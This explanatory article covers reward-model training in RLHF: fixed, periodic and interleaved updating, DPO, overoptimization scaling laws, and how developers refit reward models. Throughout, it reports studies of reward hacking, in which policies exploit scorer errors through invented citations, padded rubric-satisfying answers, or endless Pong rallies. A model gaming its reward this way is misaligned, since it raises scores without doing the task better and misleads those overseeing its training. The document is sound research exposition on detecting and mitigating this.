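# Online reward model training in RLHF and self-rewarding language models

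## What is a reward model, and what does training it online mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A model that has learned only to predict text, or to imitate example answers, can still produce unhelpful, false or unsafe responses, and nobody knows how to write a formula that scores responses for quality. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of responses and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions (in this case, responses to prompts).

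Developers usually finish training the reward model before the policy starts to train on it, then keep it fixed until the run ends. In online reward model training, they keep updating the reward model during policy training, using responses from the current or recent policy. In self-rewarding training, the policy grades its own responses. A reward model only estimates what people prefer, so it contains errors, and these methods differ mainly in the source of the information used to correct them.

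### One prompt through the pipeline

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained model learns from high-quality example responses. Next, people compare responses from the SFT model, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the SFT model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

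Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" The SFT model picks its words partly at random, so two samples give two different responses. Response A explains that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense. Response B claims that cold things rise. A labeler picks A, which gives the developers one preference pair. The labeler chooses between responses instead of scoring each one out of ten because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*, raters often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to pick a winner.

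To learn from the pair, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeler picks $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. Since $\sigma(1.2 - 0.2) \approx 0.73$, the model predicts that a labeler would pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, so a reward score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

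Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters $\phi$ to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. For the ice pair, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler had picked B, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have pushed the gap between the two scores almost three times as strongly in the opposite direction. Developers often build $r_\phi$ from a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

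No labeler takes part in the last phase. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $x\sim\mathcal{D}$ means that the prompts come from the dataset, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. With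 $\beta = 0.1$, if the policy is twenty times as likely as the reference model to write response A, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$, and A's net reward falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on responses like those of the SFT model and is less reliable on other responses. Policies can still move far from the SFT model. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run in which the average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ went above $e^{25}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for a response at that ratio would be only 2.5. Training past the point where a higher score still means a better response is called overoptimization.

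Several algorithms can do the maximizing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. If A and B were the whole group, the mean would be 0.7, so A would get +0.5 and B −0.5, and the update would make A more likely and B less likely. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a fourth "value" model in memory at once (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

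### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model is, for a given set of preference pairs, unnecessary. Their method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from a known fact about the KL-penalized objective: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

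$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average again runs over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, and the other symbols are as before. Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ takes the place of the reward score, which is why the paper's subtitle describes the language model as "secretly a reward model". To reproduce the 1.0 gap between A and B at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to shift the odds of A against B by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words.

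DPO does not use a separate reward model, but a person or an automated judge must still choose the better response in each pair. In its original form, DPO trains only on choices made before training begins.

### Other ways to score a response

A language model can replace the human labeler, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Developers give the model the prompt, the responses and an instruction to grade or compare them. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's PaLM 2-L to answer "1" or "2" to indicate the better response, and used the probability of each answer as the preference score. They averaged the scores over both orders of presentation because the order affects the model's choice. On their three tasks, the model agreed with human labels about 71% of the time.

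The instruction may contain a rubric, a list of written criteria. For summaries, Guo and colleagues spelled out coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

A verifiable reward comes from checking whether the final answer matches a known one or whether a program passes its tests. These checks are imperfect too. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed a tool that accepts 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and they left out multiple-choice problems because a model can answer those correctly without any useful reasoning.

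### Four arrangements

Suppose that thousands of updates into a run, the policy starts opening its answers with invented citations. The reward model scores these openings highly, though few of its training pairs had them. What happens next depends on whether the reward model is fixed or trained online.

A fixed reward model keeps its error for the whole training run. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the error, but the reward model receives no new judgments about the invented citations. Guo and colleagues describe keeping the reward model fixed during policy training as common practice.

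With periodic updating, the reward model is corrected between rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares several update schedules on one pipeline. For the periodic schedule, the researchers repeatedly train a policy, collect 400 batches of 64 comparisons on its responses, and refit the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. Both the reward model and the policy restart from their initial parameters each time. A simulator makes the choices in place of human labelers, using a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. With human labelers, the correction can come even later. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that because labeling takes time, each round of RLHF used the preferences available when it began, which might not cover responses from that round's models. To correct a known exploit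 more quickly, the InternLM2 developers added 20 to 100 preference pairs targeting that pattern.

Interleaved updating shortens the wait between reward model updates to a single batch. In Asghari and colleagues' version, the policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of the responses to each prompt. The reward model takes one small step on those choices, and then the policy takes a step using the updated reward model's scores. The idea is older than its use on language models. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, credits it to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and notes that, as a side effect, the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the policy's current behaviour, to limit the problems this causes.

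Interleaving does not strictly require labels. The SAVE method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model during the run using only prompts, the policy's responses, and the reward model's own scores. It is much less clear whether this could catch the invented citations, since the reward model would be learning from its own mistaken scores.

In self-rewarding training, the policy is also the judge, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. Guo and colleagues think the idea is promising because writing a response and comparing two responses are separate tasks. A model might recognize a bad citation even if it would still write one itself, but when it doesn't, there is no outside judge to catch the error.

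| Arrangement | Who judges during policy training | When the judge changes | Where new information enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | A reward model fitted beforehand | Not during the run | Only in the comparisons made before the run |
| Periodic updating | The reward model from the latest refit | Between rounds of policy training | Labels on recent policies' responses, once a round |
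| Interleaved updating | A reward model that trains alongside the policy | After each batch or every few batches | Labels on the current policy's responses; no outside labels in SAVE |
| Self-reward | The policy | Along with the policy | No outside verdict, unless developers add labels or checks |

### Two meanings of "online RLHF"

Papers use the word "online" inconsistently, and many authors apply it to training that doesn't update the scorer. Guo and colleagues call learning online if the current policy writes the responses and a preference function judges them immediately. The preference function can be human labelers, a reward model or an LLM judge, and it may stay frozen throughout. The reinforcement learning phase of ordinary RLHF is always online by this definition. Asghari and colleagues, however, call a procedure with the same phase "offline RLHF", because the reward model is finished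 before it scores the current policy's responses.

Other authors do mean that the reward model keeps learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "online RLHF" for a loop that repeats reward learning and policy learning on a growing set of preferences over the current policy's responses. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go as far as to define RLHF by an objective that is "defined and iteratively refined by the human in the loop". Dong and colleagues fall between the two uses. Their "online iterative RLHF" keeps collecting preferences on fresh responses, but because they could not afford human labels, the preferences come from a model that they trained beforehand and do not update.

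Online DPO with a fixed judge is the clearest case of the narrower meaning. At each step of the method Guo and colleagues tested, the policy writes two responses, PaLM 2-L picks one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to ordinary DPO's in 64% of comparisons, preferred ordinary DPO's in 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The two methods differed both in whose responses were labeled and in who labeled them (ordinary DPO learned from human preferences collected in advance), so either or both differences could have caused the gap.

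Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses better. They used one off-the-shelf reward model for open-ended prompts and varied only how often they synced the policy that generates responses with the policy being trained. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, the win rate was 53% with no syncing and 83% with syncing at every step. On math problems with a verifiable reward, syncing once every 100 steps was enough to beat offline DPO by about five percentage points on the Math500 test. These large gains from on-policy sampling all came with a fixed scorer, so they are not evidence for or against updating the reward model.

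## Why does a fixed reward model become unreliable as the policy trains?

As the policy trains, a fixed reward model scores responses that are less and less like the SFT model's. This is distribution shift, in which a model trained on one kind of data makes predictions about another. Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training set, but those usually come from the SFT model too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, concludes that accuracy on such comparisons does not guarantee good results.

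The optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model is wrong. If the policy instead drifted at random, distribution shift would do limited harm, because the reward model would overrate some new responses and underrate others. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the SFT model's responses opens with an invented citation. A training set of 50,000 preference pairs would contain about ten of these responses, so the reward model could overrate all of them with almost no effect on its measured accuracy. If policy training then makes the opening common, the same error affects a large share of the responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

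More comparisons of the same kind do not necessarily fix the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model with unlimited training data from the initial policy. If the model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the initial policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve can be accurate there and far off elsewhere, no matter how many points from that stretch are used. The reward errors affect the policy updates, so training may never reach the best policy. This argument would not apply to a reward model flexible enough to represent preferences exactly, but with limited data even that model could be wrong about responses it had rarely encountered.

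### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can optimize against a fixed reward model before its responses get worse. They couldn't afford enough human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which they defined as the true quality.

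They tried two kinds of optimization, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but the selected responses follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

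Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement disappears. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.9 at $d = 1$, a peak of 2.5 at $d = 5$, and no gain at $d = 10$. Beyond $d = 10$, the responses are worse than the initial policy's. For the RL formula, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give a peak of about 1.4 at $d \approx 2.7$, and the gain is gone at $d \approx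 7.4$.

Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold score. This kind of noise shrinks the improvement but can't make the gold score fall. They think the fall comes mainly from distribution shift, which the $\beta$ term captures. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding text long after it has stopped helping.

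Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and beyond that more data helped. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

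The main weakness of the design is that it uses a model in place of human labelers. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may also share errors that real labelers would expose. The experiment also leaves out cases where people choose a response that only looks better. Even so, the rise and fall does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score, and found that it fit well. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the evidence for the general shape is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

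### Learning a reward only from early behaviour

The problem was known before RLHF became a standard way to train language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players using comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. Their method kept updating the reward model, which they called a reward predictor, throughout training. In one ablation, they instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training.

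The agents performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour kept changing after the comparisons stopped. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones.

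Bad labels cannot explain this failure, because the labels in these ablations came from the game's true score. A shortage of labels cannot explain it either, because the full method used the same number (5,500 for Atari games and 700 for the robotics tasks). However, the Pong result is a poor guide to how large the effect will be for language models. These agents began with random behaviour, whereas a language model starts RLHF already able to write competent responses, so its distribution usually has less far to move.

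### Rubric-based training in 2026

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in a newer form of training. Each of their medical and science prompts has its own rubric, with criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A language model called the verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO. In each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The verifiers and rubrics stayed fixed during training.

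A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On responses from the policy before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. They calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, using the rubric's weights. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so the policy got a growing share of its new reward from the verifier's mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

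The same difference appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.316 at step 450.

The stronger verifier could not make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, responses became almost three times as long. When the panel models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the final policy to the original on 86% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78%. Their average ratings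 without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Original policy | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall drop may be somewhat exaggerated. The models judging without rubrics were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, and these instructions favour the original policy. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer answers as a correlation. The loss of conciseness is harder to dismiss, because it was nearly three points and all three judges reported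 it.

### Remedies that keep the reward model fixed

Developers can limit the damage without updating the reward model by using a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with the penalty as without it. They therefore compare the penalty's effect to stopping the run early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty also depends only on how far the policy is from the reference model, so learning to check arithmetic could be penalized as much as learning to invent citations. Mahmoud and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in all four of their main runs, and the policy still exploited GPT-4o-mini's errors. They did not test whether a larger coefficient would have prevented this.

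The right KL limit depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ random responses is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ better than average. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about the rest, so even a perfect choice among those responses can improve quality by only so much. A KL budget of $K$ imposes a separate limit. Together they give

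$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$, a larger budget cannot raise the bound, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Extra data raises the bound slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, and doubling a logarithm raises its square root by only about 41%.

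Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fits are too close to distinguish in this run. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and the theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. Neither covers a policy that changes during training or a developer who picks new comparisons in response.

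Stopping early avoids the worst of the decline, but the developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop, because in the runs with GPT-4o-mini it was highest at or near the end. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the policy with measures other than the reward model that trained it, and looking for responses with high rewards but weak support from independent checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They place the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. In each of the four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. But in the runs with the stronger verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end, while judges without the rubric preferred the original policy.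 The signal can show that the policy has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

Another option, explored in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the combined score can be the lowest individual score, or it can include a penalty for disagreement between the models. If three reward models score an answer with an invented citation 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, taking the lowest score removes most of the incentive to write it. If they score it 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, neither rule helps much, because all three models make the same mistake.

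Such shared errors do occur. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but that some forms of reward hacking worked against every member. A later review in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers shared weaknesses too. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but their mistakes fell into the same categories in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward predictors by default, so averaging was probably not enough to prevent the endless Pong rallies either.

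A stronger reward model is the most promising of these remedies, and sometimes it may be enough. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a language model judge whose reward is the estimated probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps with Qwen3-1.7B, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not widen. The judge never saw the answer key, so this is good evidence that a fixed scorer can remain accurate while the policy changes. However, the run was short, the policy was small, and every question had a definite right answer. On open-ended responses, the stronger verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' study still gave mistaken credit at a steady rate and could not penalize faults that the rubric omitted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that some of these errors are unavoidable,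 because a reward compresses many qualities into one score, and a sound proof and a fabricated one can receive the same number.

None of these remedies gives the reward model new judgments about the responses it is getting wrong. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate what such judgments could be worth. Suppose that developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and refit the reward model on fresh comparisons before each new stage. Each stage covers a distance of $d/k$, so the total gain is

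$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With the earlier values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain at $d \approx 7.4$ is zero with a single reward model and about 2.6 with two stages. This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after every refit and that the distances add up across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption with repeated refits, and they expect the formula to break down when the stages become too short.

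## How well does it work to keep updating the reward model with new preference labels?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic repeatedly retrained their reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They suspected that the models became unreliable at high scores because few of the training comparisons included responses that good. They used their best policy to write new responses, asked crowdworkers to compare them, and trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons combined. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. They call the method "iterated online RLHF", but it is a form of periodic updating because they trained a new model in every round instead of continuing with the last one.

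RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and labelers can't judge alternatives they never see. To keep some variety, Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers responses from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

Crowdworkers preferred the final policies to ones trained without the new data. But the final policies also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. For one policy, they trained the reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. For the other, they used an equally large set, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the initial model, best-of-$n$ sampling with an early reward model (usually with $n = 16$), and the RLHF policies from the weekly rounds. All other settings were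 the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the initial model's responses. It is weaker evidence for weekly updating, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs only one early reward model. The runs also used different prompts, because each drew them mainly from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better whichever policy wrote the responses.

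Even after refitting, the reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on only 74% of held-out comparisons of the initial model's responses, 70% for best-of-$n$ responses, and 67% for responses from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues take this drop to mean that good responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model's scores still did not match the crowdworkers' preferences as the last policies trained.

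New labels also can't correct the labelers' mistakes. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If a policy started opening its answers with invented citations, these labelers might prefer those answers, and refitting the reward model to their labels would then reinforce the error.

### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

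Meta also collected labels weekly for its Llama 2-Chat models, totaling over 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two model variants. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy's responses change, so Meta gathered comparisons of the latest policy's responses before training the next policy. Meta produced five successive RLHF versions this way. It trained most of them by rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several responses to a prompt and is then trained to imitate the one with the highest reward score.

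The third version, which learned only from the second version's responses, got worse than earlier versions at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and says this solved the problem, but gives no figures. An up-to-date reward model apparently did not stop the policy from losing a skill when the training responses came from too narrow a source.

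To check for reward hacking, Meta also scored the policies with a second reward model trained on public preference data. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent divergence. This is a guess, because Meta did not report a comparison run with a fixed reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters, using different prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in about 32.5%, and called 31.5% ties.

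Developers have continued to work in rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. It reports sustained gains in user engagement. But it is impossible to tell from a sequence of improving versions how much of the gain came from the reward model, and higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher quality.

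### Patching a known exploit

InternLM2's developers ran three rounds of RLHF and corrected the reward model between rounds in two ways. In the slower method, which resembles Anthropic's and Meta's, professional annotators compared responses from the SFT model and from early and late stages of policy training. These comparisons gave the reward model examples from the whole range of scores.

The faster one targets a specific exploit. After each round, the developers looked for signs of reward hacking and built preference pairs by comparing responses from early and late in that round. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, 20 to 100 of these pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding the pattern. Such a small number is plausible. In the earlier example, about ten of the responses in 50,000 ordinary preference pairs opened with an invented citation, and some of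 those may have won for other reasons. Fifty pairs in which the invented citation always loses would teach the reward model much more about it. But someone has to notice the exploit first, and the developers don't report a controlled comparison to support the effect they describe.

Refitting also creates a practical problem, because a new reward model may spread its scores more widely than the old one. If the spread doubled, a KL penalty with the same coefficient would be only half as strong relative to the reward. The InternLM2 developers prevented this by adding a penalty to the reward model's loss for each score $s$:

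$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\big(\log(s+5) + \log(5-s)\big)$$

The penalty grows without limit as a score approaches −5 or 5, which keeps the scores of every refitted model in the same range. The developers could then reuse their PPO settings with each new reward model.

### How often to relabel, and what to keep

Developers who update in rounds have to decide how long to train the policy before collecting new labels. If they collect labels too soon, they waste information, because the policy could still learn more from the existing ones. If they wait too long, the policy starts producing responses that the reward model scores unreliably. This overoptimization is hard to notice between rounds, because developers don't yet have the labels on the policy's current responses that they would need to detect it directly. KL divergence and disagreement among several reward models can give a rough warning.

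The policy also determines which responses the labelers see. If the reward model overrates invented citations, the policy produces more of them, which gives labelers many chances to reject them. But if it underrates short answers, labelers can't correct the error because the policy stops producing them. Underrating errors can build up over several rounds, especially once the policy no longer produces varied responses.

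Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what developers should carry from one round to the next. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced the labelers and provided 1,000 comparisons per round. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies could move far from the SFT model.

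In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it fell below zero. When the policy was restarted from the SFT model each round, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at high divergences. This held even when the researchers trained each reward model only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. The last reward model then had no more data than the first, so the improvement most likely came from using a more recent policy's responses. This setup therefore tests the effect of fresh responses more directly than Anthropic's experiment.

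Keeping all the old comparisons worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Much of this advantage probably came from having more data, since the combined set was four times as large by the last round. When the researchers kept the size constant by sampling from all the rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. They also tried averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far, but neither clearly beat using the latest one. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores worked almost as well as combining the data.

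The results also depended on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was receiving new labels. They blame the long training, which had reduced the variety of the policy's responses. If a policy almost always gives the same response, even an accurate reward model has few better ones to reinforce.

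They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. Scores improved steadily, but after four rounds they were still below those from full restarts, and the method could not recover the most overoptimized runs. A full restart discards what the policy learned in the previous round, but Bai and colleagues and Meta both used full restarts. Both also kept their earlier comparisons, so their choices were close to the best settings in this experiment.

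The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The models were tiny by current standards and the KL divergences were very large, so the size of these effects may differ in normal training runs. For comparison, Anthropic's run from the first section, which had an unusually large shift, reached an average log-ratio of about 25. Up to a KL divergence of about 50, the different ways of combining reward models and data gave similar results.

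### One batch of interleaved updating

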